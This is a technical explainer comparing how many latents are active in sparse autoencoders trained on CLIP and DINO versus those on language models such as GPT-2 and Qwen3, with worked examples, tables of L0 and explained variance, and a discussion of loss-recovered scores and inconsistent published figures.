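# Sparse autoencoders on vision models: how sparse they are beside those on language models, and whether their reconstructions can lower a model's loss

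## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct the internal activations of another, larger network. It must reconstruct them from a long vector in which most entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, and a latent is active when its value is above zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, hope that individual latents will each stand for one thing a person can name. They call a latent a feature when they interpret it this way.

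The method was developed mainly on language models. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace it from small models in late 2023 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. Researchers working on vision models have had fewer tools and fewer trained SAEs. To fill that gap, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, released an open-source toolkit with more than 80 sets of SAE weights for two widely used image models, CLIP and DINO.

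### Tokens, layers and patches

CLIP's image encoder and DINO are transformers, like the GPT models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, called tokens, and keeps a vector of numbers for each. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most of the SAEs discussed here reconstruct it as it stands after one particular layer.

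A vision transformer does the same with a picture. It cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called a spatial token. It also adds one learned token, the class token or CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the picture and is used to summarize the whole image. CLIP ViT-B/32, the model behind most of the measurements, has twelve layers and patches 32 pixels wide. A 224 by 224 pixel image therefore becomes a 7 by 7 grid of 49 spatial tokens, and the CLS token brings the total to 50. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers. Smaller patches produce more tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used a version of DINOv2, DINO's successor, whose 14-pixel patches divide an image of the same size into 256 patches.

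CLIP learned from pictures that came with captions. It has an image encoder $M_{\text{image}}$ and a text encoder $M_{\text{text}}$, which map an image $I$ and a text $t$ into the same space. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, give the measure of agreement between the two, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|_2\,\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|_2}.$$

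Training raises this number for a picture and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The trained model can then classify images without further training. To classify an image, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a tabby cat", encodes all the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence encoding is closest to the image's.

DINO is a self-supervised model, trained without captions or labels. Its training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The two receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.

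### Why a short list

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time, where each neuron is one entry of the vector, fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shu and colleagues repeat an example of a language model neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A common explanation is superposition, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives as the reason for the method. A space of 768 dimensions can have only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that a network gives each concept its own direction and uses far more directions than it has dimensions. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are present in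 any one input. If networks work like this, the right description of an activation is a short list of directions from a very long dictionary, and an SAE that needs a long list may have found the wrong dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that a faithful and readable short list would be worth having even if the hypothesis were false.

Limiting the number of active latents also matters because copying activations is easy and reveals nothing when enough latents are active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the width of the model. In the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025), for example, principal component analysis, which rotates data onto new axes, copies every activation perfectly with about as many active entries as the model has dimensions.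 Having few active latents doesn't guarantee an informative reconstruction either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could copy everything with one active latent per token by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation.

### Encoder, decoder and training

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, into a much longer vector of latents $f(x)$, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximate copy $\hat{x}$. In the version with a ReLU, the function that replaces every negative number with zero, the equations are

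$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in the model's activation space, so the copy is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. The SAEs in the Prisma paper expand 768 dimensions to 49,152 latents, a factor of 64. Although shallow, an SAE of this size has about 75 million weights (2 × 768 × 49,152) for a single layer of the model.

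Training a ReLU SAE minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latents, multiplied by the L1 coefficient $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero and makes the copy worse. The sum stands in for the number of active latents, which would be the better thing to penalise but changes in whole steps and so gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Training could also lower the sum without deactivating any latents, by shrinking every latent and lengthening its direction to match. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by holding each direction at length one.

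The substitute also makes latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an SAE has one latent, the true value is 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the latent's value, and the minimum is at $f = 1/2$. The latent is half its proper size, even though $f = 1$ would reconstruct the value exactly.

TopK SAEs avoid the penalty altogether. The encoder computes all the latents, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

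$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big).$$

The squared error is then the only essential term in the training loss. The researcher sets the number of active latents, $k$, before training, whereas with a ReLU SAE the researcher can only influence that number through $\lambda$ and measure it after training. The drawback is that a patch of empty sky gets as many active latents as a patch full of detail.

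Both kinds can have dead latents, which no longer activate for any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures, so the size of a dictionary can overstate how many of its latents are in use.

### A worked reconstruction

Suppose each activation in a tiny vision model is a vector of four numbers, and the model's SAE has eight latents, with the offsets set to zero. For one patch of a bird photograph, the activation is $x = (3.1,\ 5.0,\ 2.4,\ 0.7)$, and the encoder leaves three latents active. The latents' labels are invented, though Stevens and colleagues report latents for blue feathers and for sand in real models.

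| Latent | Value | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue feathers | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3.0, 4.0, 0, 0) |
| curved edge | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| sand | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | | | (3.0, 5.2, 2.2, 0.8) |

The copy differs from the original by (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1), a squared error of 0.10. A TopK SAE with the same weights and $k = 2$ would drop the sand latent, and the squared error would rise to 1.18. Fewer active latents give a shorter description but a worse copy, a trade-off that applies to every SAE.

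The short list of active latents is useful because one can edit it. Stevens and colleagues turned down a "blue feathers" latent in CLIP's activations for a photograph of a blue jay, and a classifier applied to those activations then predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In such edits, they compute the error $x - \hat{x}$ before changing the latent and add it back afterwards, so that only the chosen latent changes. The tests of whole reconstructions described below leave the error out.

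### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

**L0** is the average number of active latents per token. The bird patch above has 3. If two other patches had 5 and 10, the L0 over all three would be 6. A TopK SAE has an L0 of $k$ by construction.

**Explained variance** is the share of the variation in the activations that the copy captures. The yardstick is a lazy copy that always gives the mean activation $\bar{x}$, whatever the input:

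$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{average of } \|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

In the toy model, let the mean activation be (1.1, 3.0, 1.4, 0.7). The bird patch then lies at a squared distance of 9 from the mean. With three latents the error of 0.10 leaves about 1% unexplained, and with two latents the error of 1.18 leaves about 13%. (A real score averages over many tokens before dividing.)

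An SAE can score well here and still have poor latents. In *SynthSAEBench*'s (2026) tests on artificial data, the type of SAE with the best explained variance did poorly on the measures of latent quality, and the type with the best latents had poor explained variance.

Explained variance also treats all errors of the same size alike, although the model's later layers may depend heavily on one direction and hardly at all on another. The **spliced loss** reflects these differences. It is the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at the chosen layer and the remaining layers run as usual. For a language model, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. CLIP and DINO don't predict next tokens, so a cross-entropy for them has to come from another task, such as image classification.

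A raw loss is hard to judge by itself, and researchers often place it on a scale between two reference points. One is the original loss, with the model left alone. The other is the loss under **zero ablation**, with the activation at that layer set to zero. **Loss recovered** is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{zero-ablation loss} - \text{spliced loss}}{\text{zero-ablation loss} - \text{original loss}}.$$

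Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token. Setting one layer's output to zero raises the loss to 10.0, and replacing that output with the SAE's reconstruction gives a loss of 3.2. The SAE has recovered (10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 6.8 / 7.0, or 97.1%, of the loss. An SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0%, and one that copies the layer's output perfectly scores 100%.

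The formula allows scores above 100%. If the spliced loss were 2.9, the score would be 7.1 / 7.0, or 101.4%. A spliced loss above 10.0 would give a negative score. A perfect copy scores exactly 100% because it leaves the model unchanged. Errors in the copy change the model, and that change could in principle lower the loss.

The score also depends heavily on how much zero ablation raises the loss. If zeroing the layer had raised the loss only to 3.4, the same spliced loss of 3.2 would have scored 50%. Zeroing the whole residual stream usually raises a language model's loss so much that almost any SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 and it scored 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

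### Two uses of the word "sparsity"

A sparse vector has few non-zero entries, so a high L0 means low sparsity, but the literature sometimes uses "sparsity" for L0 itself. In the abstract of the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues use the strict sense when they write that vision SAEs can show "substantially lower sparsity patterns than language SAEs". Their heading over the measurements describes vision sparsity as "Higher", and the text just below it lists "low sparsity" as a mark of a good SAE, where the phrase can only mean a low L0. The abstract and the heading describe the same result, which is that more latents are active in vision. *SAEBench* also uses "sparsity" for L0 when it describes the principal-component baseline, in which nearly every entry is active, as having "very high L0 sparsity".

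Joseph and colleagues observed that SAEs that reconstruct CLIP's activations well have many more active latents per token than SAEs on language models. They also found that splicing an SAE's reconstruction into CLIP or DINO sometimes lowers the model's loss.

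## How many latents are active in vision and in language models

The comparison began with CLIP ViT-B/32. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on its residual stream after each of the twelve layers, with 49,152 latents in every SAE. They trained their general-purpose SAEs on one pass through ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some were ReLU SAEs, with L1 coefficients from 10⁻¹² to 1, and others were TopK SAEs, with k at 64, 128 or 256. To limit dead latents, they added ghost gradients, a term in the training loss that gives such latents a signal to learn from.

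The ReLU SAEs had 300 to 700 active latents per spatial token. The researchers took the language-model counts from SAEs that Joseph Bloom released in 2024 for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose residual stream is also 768 numbers wide. Those SAEs averaged 20 to 50 active latents per token.

Joseph and colleagues report a 3- to 14-fold gap, but the ranges they quote imply a gap of between 6-fold (300 to 50) and 35-fold (700 to 20). A ratio of 3 is impossible if both ranges hold at every layer, so at least one range must be approximate, but the direction of the difference is clear.

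The count also varies within a picture, with more active latents in patches near the centre than in patches near the edge. Joseph and colleagues mapped this for the SAE at layer 0, the first layer, and found the same bias at every later layer. They take it as a sign that the centre of a photograph holds more information. They also found that the count varies widely between spatial tokens, which they connect with a few tokens whose vectors are unusually long.

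The CLS token, by contrast, has about as few active latents in the early layers as a token in a language model does, but the number climbs steeply around layers 6 and 7.

All these counts depend on the SAE's training settings. The steering paper includes SAEs trained on the outputs of the MLP blocks with four different L1 coefficients. At layer 0, the average token had 57 active latents with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ and 598 with a coefficient of 10⁻⁵. At layer 4, the two counts were 406 and 1,975. A range such as 300 to 700 therefore reflects the choice of penalty as well as CLIP itself.

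### Counts by layer and kind of token

The Prisma paper, from the same group, has the fullest set of measurements. Joseph and colleagues again used 49,152 latents, one pass through ImageNet and ghost gradients. This time they trained three sets of SAEs for CLIP, one on all 50 tokens of each image, one on the 49 spatial tokens alone, and one on the CLS token alone. The CLS set had far less training data, because each image has only one CLS token. For DINO they trained one set, on all tokens.

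The table shows the average number of active latents per token for the ReLU SAEs on the residual stream, rounded to whole numbers. The third column uses the same SAEs as the second but counts only the latents active on the CLS token.

| Layer | CLIP, all tokens | CLS token in the all-token SAE | CLIP, spatial tokens only | CLIP, CLS token only | DINO, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 989 | 935 | 507 |
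| 1 | 1,508 | 27 | 758 | 314 | 549 |
| 2 | 718 | 10 | 1,008 | 712 | 812 |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 935 | 687 | 989 |
| 4 | 2,068 | 157 | 965 | 681 | 876 |
| 5 | 1,954 | 229 | 966 | 507 | 1,001 |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 1,007 | 424 | 962 |
| 7 | 1,688 | 494 | 984 | 493 | 1,086 |
| 8 | 1,571 | 791 | 965 | 623 | 530 |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 855 | 522 | 1,105 |
| 10 | 1,293 | 1,010 | 89 | 534 | 835 |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 829 | 386 | 1,085 |

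Joseph and colleagues give 12 to 74 active latents per token for GPT-2 small, a somewhat wider range than the one in the steering paper. They also say that TopK SAEs on language models perform best with k between 32 and 256.

The paper summarizes the CLIP counts as approximately 500 or more active latents per patch, but the twelve all-token SAEs average about 1,550 and the spatial-only SAEs about 860. SAEs on the outputs of CLIP's MLP blocks have similar counts, from 604 to 1,901. These figures are well above the 300 to 700 in the steering paper, even though the model, dictionary size and training images are the same.

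The number of active latents exceeds 768, the width of the models' vectors, in eleven of the twelve all-token SAEs on CLIP, ten of the twelve spatial-only SAEs and nine of the twelve on DINO. An SAE can easily copy an activation with that many active latents, so these SAEs offer little evidence that CLIP's activations have a short description. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors are also 768 wide, 74 active latents is less than a tenth of the width.

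The entries for the spatial-only SAE at layer 10 (89) and the all-token SAE at layer 2 (718) are much lower than their neighbours. Both SAEs had a stronger L1 penalty than the others in their column and reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The third column shows that the CLS token has 10 to 40 active latents in the first three layers and more than 1,000 in the last three. In the outputs of the MLP blocks, the number rises earlier, from 98 at layer 1 to 648 at layer 3 and 1,115 at layer 4. This would fit a CLS token that starts with almost no information and collects information about the image as it passes through the network.

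The SAEs trained on the CLS token alone show no such rise. They have 935 active latents at layer 0 and 386 at layer 11. At layer 0, the CLS token has only 40 active latents in the SAE trained on all tokens. The rise around layers 6 and 7 appears only in the SAEs trained on all tokens together, so it isn't a direct measure of how much the CLS token contains.

In the CLS-only SAE at layer 2, only 2.5% of the latents ever activated, about 1,250 of the 49,152. The average image activated 712 latents, or 57% of those in use, so this SAE is hardly sparse despite its large dictionary. By layer 11, nearly every latent was in use and the average image activated less than 1% of them.

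DINO's CLS token doesn't start out sparse either. It has 347 active latents at layer 0 and 959 at layer 1, and from layer 6 on its count is within about 5% of the average over all tokens. The early sparseness of the CLS token is therefore a finding about CLIP with one kind of SAE.

The Prisma release also includes TopK SAEs, with k set to 64 for the CLS token and to 64 or 128 for spatial tokens. Because k is chosen in advance, their L0 doesn't show how many latents vision needs. Joseph and colleagues found that some latents in these SAEs responded to several unrelated things, and suggested that a larger k may be necessary. But with 64 active latents, the CLS SAEs explained 84% to 96% of the variance, as much as or more than the CLS-only ReLU SAEs at most layers. Reconstructing the CLS token this well therefore doesn't require as many active latents as the ReLU SAEs with high counts use.

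Joseph and colleagues set k much higher, between 256 and 1,024, for CLIP's transcoders. A transcoder is a related tool that predicts an MLP block's output from its input through a sparse set of latents.

### Language models since GPT-2

Newer SAEs on larger language models often have more active latents per token than those on GPT-2 small, but still far fewer than the Prisma SAEs on CLIP.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Each SAE has 50 or 100 active latents. This count does not grow with the model, although the vectors range in length from 2,048 to 5,120 numbers and the dictionaries from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents.

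In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. In these SAEs, each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it, so the number of active latents can differ from token to token. Training steers the average number towards a target, which was set at 80 or 160. Doubling the target made little difference to the explained variance but generally brought the model's spliced loss closer to its original loss.

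*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the average number of active latents per token for SAEs with about 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B. These are BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. The averages fall into two groups, 63 to 87 and 128 to 170. Loss recovered was between 96.8% and 98.9%.

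Google's SAEs for its Gemma models have similar numbers of active latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists about 114 for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B with a nominal count of 100, and about 20 for an SAE on Gemma 3 1B from the "small" setting. The highest count among these recent examples is k = 192, for the SAEs on two Qwen3 models in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026).

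Recent practice in language models therefore ranges from about 20 to 192 active latents per token. The gap between vision and language is smaller when measured against the top of that range than against GPT-2. The steering paper's lowest figure for CLIP, 300, is about 1.6 times that maximum, though the Prisma paper's all-token SAEs, at 718 to 2,068, are still at least 3.7 times as high.

Relative to the width of the model's vectors, however, the gap looks larger with the newer models. An SAE with 100 active latents on Qwen3-8B uses about 2.4% as many latents as the model's vectors have dimensions (4,096). The 300 to 700 active latents in the steering paper amount to 39% to 91% of CLIP's 768 dimensions, and the spatial-only SAEs in the Prisma paper reach 131%. Which comparison matters more depends on whether one expects a wider model to need more active latents. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same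 settings for models of different widths, which suggests that language-model researchers don't generally assume so.

Most of the language-model figures are also researchers' choices of a workable number of active latents, usually one that gives good enough reconstructions and interpretable latents. They don't establish that a language model's activations consist of 50 or 100 parts.

### Vision SAEs with few active latents

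Two vision SAEs from 2024 have numbers of active latents within the range seen in language models. Both are on CLIP models larger than ViT-B/32 and work on a single vector that summarises the whole image.

Hugo Fry trained a ReLU SAE on the CLS token in the residual stream of CLIP ViT-L, at one of the later layers. The SAE expanded the 1,024-dimensional vectors there by a factor of 64, to 65,536 latents, of which the average image activated 26. It explained 86% of the variance, and Fry found no dead latents over about 524,000 images. Like the later Prisma SAEs, it was trained on ImageNet-1k with ghost gradients. The L1 coefficient was 8 × 10⁻⁵.

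An average of 26 is lower than many of the language figures and a small fraction of the 314 to 935 in Prisma's CLS-only SAEs. But a single image can activate far more latents than the average. Fry also trained a smaller SAE on the same activations, with 16,384 latents and again an average of about 26. One image activated 6,458 of its latents, which is 39% of the dictionary and about 250 times the average.

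Even a few such images can raise the mean well above the typical count. If one image in 500 activated 6,458 latents and the others activated 13 each, the mean would be 25.9, about twice the count for nearly every image. Fry did not say how common the extreme images are, so the typical count could be close to 26 or well below it.

The outlier probably comes from a quirk of the SAE. Most of its latents belonged to a cluster that rarely activates, and their encoder directions are almost identical. An image that lies in that direction activates thousands of them at once. Fry concluded that the cluster represents a single feature. If so, an L0 of 6,458 would be a very poor measure of how many different things the SAE had found in the image.

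The same caution applies to the high counts. The Prisma tables give only means, and the counts for spatial tokens in the steering paper vary widely. A few tokens with very many active latents could raise those means too, although they could hardly explain means above 700 at almost every layer.

*Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating, and Controlling CLIP with Sparse Autoencoders* (Gytis Daujotas, 2024) reports the second low count, an average of about 60 active latents per image. Its SAE reconstructs the image embedding, the final vector that CLIP's encoder outputs for the whole picture. The embedding has 1,280 numbers and the ReLU SAE has 81,920 latents, again 64 times as many. Daujotas trained the SAE on 5 million images from LAION-2B, the large collection of captioned web images also used to train that version of CLIP. About 26% of the latents were dead, and the explained variance was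 65%.

Daujotas had no fixed target for the number of active latents and chose between training runs by looking at pictures of what the latents represented. SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have broader latents, which represented a subject in general, and they reconstructed the embedding less accurately. SAEs with more active latents could have separate latents for particular details of the same subject. Daujotas also remarks that SAEs on CLIP can find hundreds of active features in an image, several times the average for Daujotas's SAE.

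The number of active latents is 2.5% of the vector's width for Fry's SAE and 4.7% for Daujotas's, both within the range of the GPT-2 SAEs. So a vision SAE does not need hundreds of active latents. But both SAEs encode summaries of a whole image, whereas Joseph and colleagues stress the gap between language tokens and spatial tokens. Among the ReLU SAEs for spatial tokens in the Prisma tables, only the one at layer 10 has a comparably low count, with 89 active latents.

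The number of latents active on a summary vector ranges from 10 to 1,189 across these CLIP SAEs. The SAEs differ in CLIP model, layer, training images and penalty, so we can't tell from the counts alone which difference matters most.

### The figure of 122,631

In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues report a number far outside all these ranges, an "extreme L0 of 122,631 per CLS token" for a pretrained SAE from Kandinsky's encoder, for which they cite Daujotas. Kandinsky 2.2 is an image generator that can turn a CLIP image embedding back into a picture. Daujotas used Kandinsky 2.2 to show how editing an image's latents changes the image.

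An average of 122,631 active latents doesn't fit what Daujotas reported. The SAE with about 60 active latents has only 81,920 in total. Joseph and colleagues cite an earlier, larger SAE that Daujotas trained on 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings. It had 163,840 latents, enough for 122,631 to be active at once. Daujotas gave no L0 for it, but found that only about 58,000 of its latents ever activated on the dataset, which is less than half of 122,631.

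The figure of 122,631 may be a sum over all the tokens of an image. The steering paper lists such sums for CLIP's MLP outputs next to the counts per token. The sums are 46 to 50 times the counts per token, as expected with 50 tokens. The largest is about 94,000, so a sum of 122,631 would be plausible.

Joseph and colleagues' later use of the 122,631 figure also suggests that it is a sum over patches rather than the count for one CLS token. They convert it to about 479 active latents per patch, which matches 122,631 divided by 256, the number of spatial tokens per image in an encoder with 14-pixel patches like the one Daujotas used. They then scale the result down to about 120 to match the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can process at a time. If 122,631 is a sum over patches, 479 is the average per token, and it falls within the range of 300 to 700 that the steering paper found for CLIP's spatial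 tokens. Dividing the count for one CLS token by the number of patches would not give the number of latents active on any token.

A sum over patches doesn't match the SAE either. Daujotas trained it on one embedding per image, so in normal use there are no patches to add up. Someone could have applied it to the encoder's spatial tokens, which it wasn't trained on, but neither Daujotas nor Joseph and colleagues describe doing so, and the Prisma paper explicitly says the count is for the CLS token. The published accounts can't be reconciled, so the figure of 122,631 isn't usable evidence about how many latents are active in vision models until someone repeats the measurement.

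## Whether the two are compared on equal terms

The number of active latents depends on an SAE's settings as well as on the model, so the gap between CLIP and GPT-2 depends partly on how closely their SAEs' settings match.

### What the penalty does to the count

The counts quoted earlier for SAEs on CLIP's MLP outputs come from a larger set, for which Joseph and colleagues used four L1 coefficients on each of the first six blocks. The table shows the average number of active latents per token, with the explained variance in brackets.

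| Layer | L1 coefficient 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 (89.2%) | 85 (91.0%) | 160 (94.3%) | 598 (98.7%) |
| 1 | 250 (81.7%) | 330 (85.1%) | 593 (90.7%) | 1,479 (98.4%) |
| 2 | 294 (81.7%) | 390 (85.0%) | 691 (90.3%) | 1,939 (98.1%) |
| 3 | 417 (77.7%) | 573 (82.3%) | 973 (88.6%) | 1,978 (98.2%) |
| 4 | 406 (77.1%) | 560 (81.6%) | 985 (88.3%) | 1,975 (98.2%) |
| 5 | 368 (76.8%) | 507 (81.0%) | 930 (88.2%) | 1,841 (98.3%) |

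Explained variance takes more latents to raise as it gets higher. At layer 3, going from 77.7% to 88.6% takes about 560 more active latents, and going from there to 98.2% takes about 1,000 more. The share of the model's loss that the SAE recovers changes less, from 92.9% with 417 active latents to 99.4% with 1,978.

The number of active latents needed for the same quality of reconstruction also varies between layers. To explain 88% to 89% of the variance, the SAE at layer 0 needs 57, and those at layers 3 to 5 need 930 to 985. This 17-fold difference within one model is larger than the 3- to 14-fold gap that Joseph and colleagues report between CLIP and GPT-2. However, the SAEs in this sweep reconstruct MLP outputs, while the comparison with GPT-2 uses the residual stream.

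The CLS token's number of active latents depends even more on the penalty. At layer 3, it has 7 active latents with the strongest penalty and 629 with the weakest. From layer 0 to layer 5, the count grows from 3 to 31 with the strongest penalty and from 36 to 1,285 with the weakest. The growth may well reflect something in CLIP, but its size depends on the researcher's choice of penalty.

### The penalties behind the Prisma counts

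In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues list the L1 coefficient of every ReLU SAE on CLIP. The all-token SAEs on the residual stream had a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, except the one at layer 2, which had 5 × 10⁻⁵. Eleven of the twelve spatial-only SAEs had far smaller coefficients, from 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁷, and explained 99% of the variance.

Such a penalty could be weak. As in the earlier example of shrinkage, it lowers by $\lambda/2$ the value of a latent whose direction overlaps with no other, so it switches the latent off only when its value without the penalty would be below $\lambda/2$. If the training code averages the squared error over the 768 dimensions instead of summing it, the threshold rises to $384\lambda$. That is about 0.000004 for $\lambda = 10^{-8}$, a typical value for the spatial-only SAEs, and about 0.04 for $\lambda = 10^{-4}$.

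By this calculation, most of the spatial-only SAEs had almost no penalty, but their counts of active latents don't quite fit this. A ReLU SAE without an effective penalty could leave half its latents active, since a random direction gives a positive value about half the time. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained ReLU SAEs on vision models and ended up with 50% of the latents active. The spatial-only SAE at layer 0 had the smallest penalty coefficient of all, 10⁻¹², yet only 2% of its latents are active on an average token.

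The sparsity coefficients of the two sets of SAEs may also be on different scales. At layer 0, the all-token SAE has 1,111 active latents with a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, and the spatial-only SAE has 989 with a coefficient ten million times smaller, although a weaker penalty should give more active latents. The Prisma toolkit has an option to rescale activations before training, which would change the effect of a given coefficient. Doubling the activations multiplies the squared error by four but the penalty only by two, so the same coefficient has half the effect. Joseph and colleagues also tried learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, which may be another source of differences between SAEs.

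The exact strength of the penalty is therefore uncertain, but an explained variance of 99% puts these SAEs at the end of the trade-off where reconstruction is accurate but many latents are active. Their counts of 750 to 1,000 active latents don't show how many a useful SAE on CLIP needs.

The spatial-only SAE at layer 10 was trained with a stronger penalty. Its coefficient of 10⁻⁴ is close to the one Fry used for the SAE with 26 active latents on CLIP's CLS token. It has 89 active latents per token and explains 72% of the variance, but still recovers 98.85% of the loss, with a spliced loss of 6.7638 against an original loss of 6.7621. The all-token SAE at the same layer has 1,293 active latents, explains 98.4% of the variance and recovers 100.8% of the loss. The spatial-only SAE thus has 93% fewer active latents and a much worse reconstruction, but only a slightly worse loss.

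The layer-10 SAE is close to language SAEs in both the number of active latents and the share of loss recovered. The SAEs on Qwen3-8B described earlier had 63 to 170 active latents and recovered 96.8% to 98.9% of the loss. But this is weak evidence that the vision and language SAEs are equally good, because CLIP's loss rises by only 0.146 even under zero ablation.

### More active latents than dimensions

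Many of the Prisma SAEs have more active latents than the activations have dimensions, but no reconstruction needs that many. If 1,000 latents are active in a space of 768 dimensions, their directions can't all be independent, so some weighted sum of them equals zero. Subtracting a multiple of this sum changes the latents' values but not the reconstruction. One can choose the multiple so that one latent reaches zero and none becomes negative, which leaves 999 active latents. Repeating this step brings the number down to 768 or fewer.

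A ReLU encoder computes every latent in one step, without accounting for what the other latents contribute, so many latents can be active for overlapping parts of the same activation. The highest L0 among the all-token SAEs, 2,068, therefore partly reflects how the encoder works and can't measure how many parts an activation has.

Such an SAE is sparse only relative to its dictionary. Its 2,068 active latents are 4% of the 49,152 available, but they describe 768 numbers with 2,068 numbers, plus a record of which latents are active. This description could still be useful if each latent had a clear meaning. But other combinations of latents from the same dictionary would give the same reconstruction, so there is little reason to treat this one as the network's own. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a theorem by Donoho and Elad that a combination is unique if it uses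 few enough latents, given how much the dictionary's directions overlap.

A different encoder can find much shorter lists. Chiaburu and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and at each step take the one that best fits the remaining error. They trained all three on spatial tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. For DINOv2 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the results were:

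| SAE type | Share of latents active | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 92.5% |
| TopK | 20% | 91.8% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 97.9% |

The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction with about a sixtieth of the ReLU SAE's active latents. Its reconstruction wasn't the best in every test, but its explained variance was always between 89% and 99% across three models and three datasets. The datasets had at most about 20,000 images, so the advantage may not hold for SAEs trained on all of ImageNet. Even so, the type of SAE can change the number of active latents for a vision model by more than the reported gap between vision and language models.

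### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Explained variance is the most obvious thing to match. Joseph and colleagues write that the CLIP SAEs have an explained variance comparable to that of language SAEs, but they give no figure for the GPT-2 SAEs in either paper. If the GPT-2 SAEs explain much less than 98% of the variance, part of the gap in sparsity comes from the extra latents that the CLIP SAEs use to explain the last few percentage points.

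The difference in explained variance could account for a large part of the gap. The steering paper also covers TopK SAEs on all tokens of CLIP's residual stream, with 64 active latents. From layer 1 to layer 11, they explain between 68% and 83% of the variance, averaging 77%. The all-token ReLU SAEs in the Prisma paper explain about 98% at ten of these eleven layers, but with 1,293 to 2,068 active latents. So 64 latents explain most of the variance, and explaining another 20 points or so takes well over a thousand more. Without the same figures for GPT-2, we can't tell how much of the gap would remain at equal explained variance.

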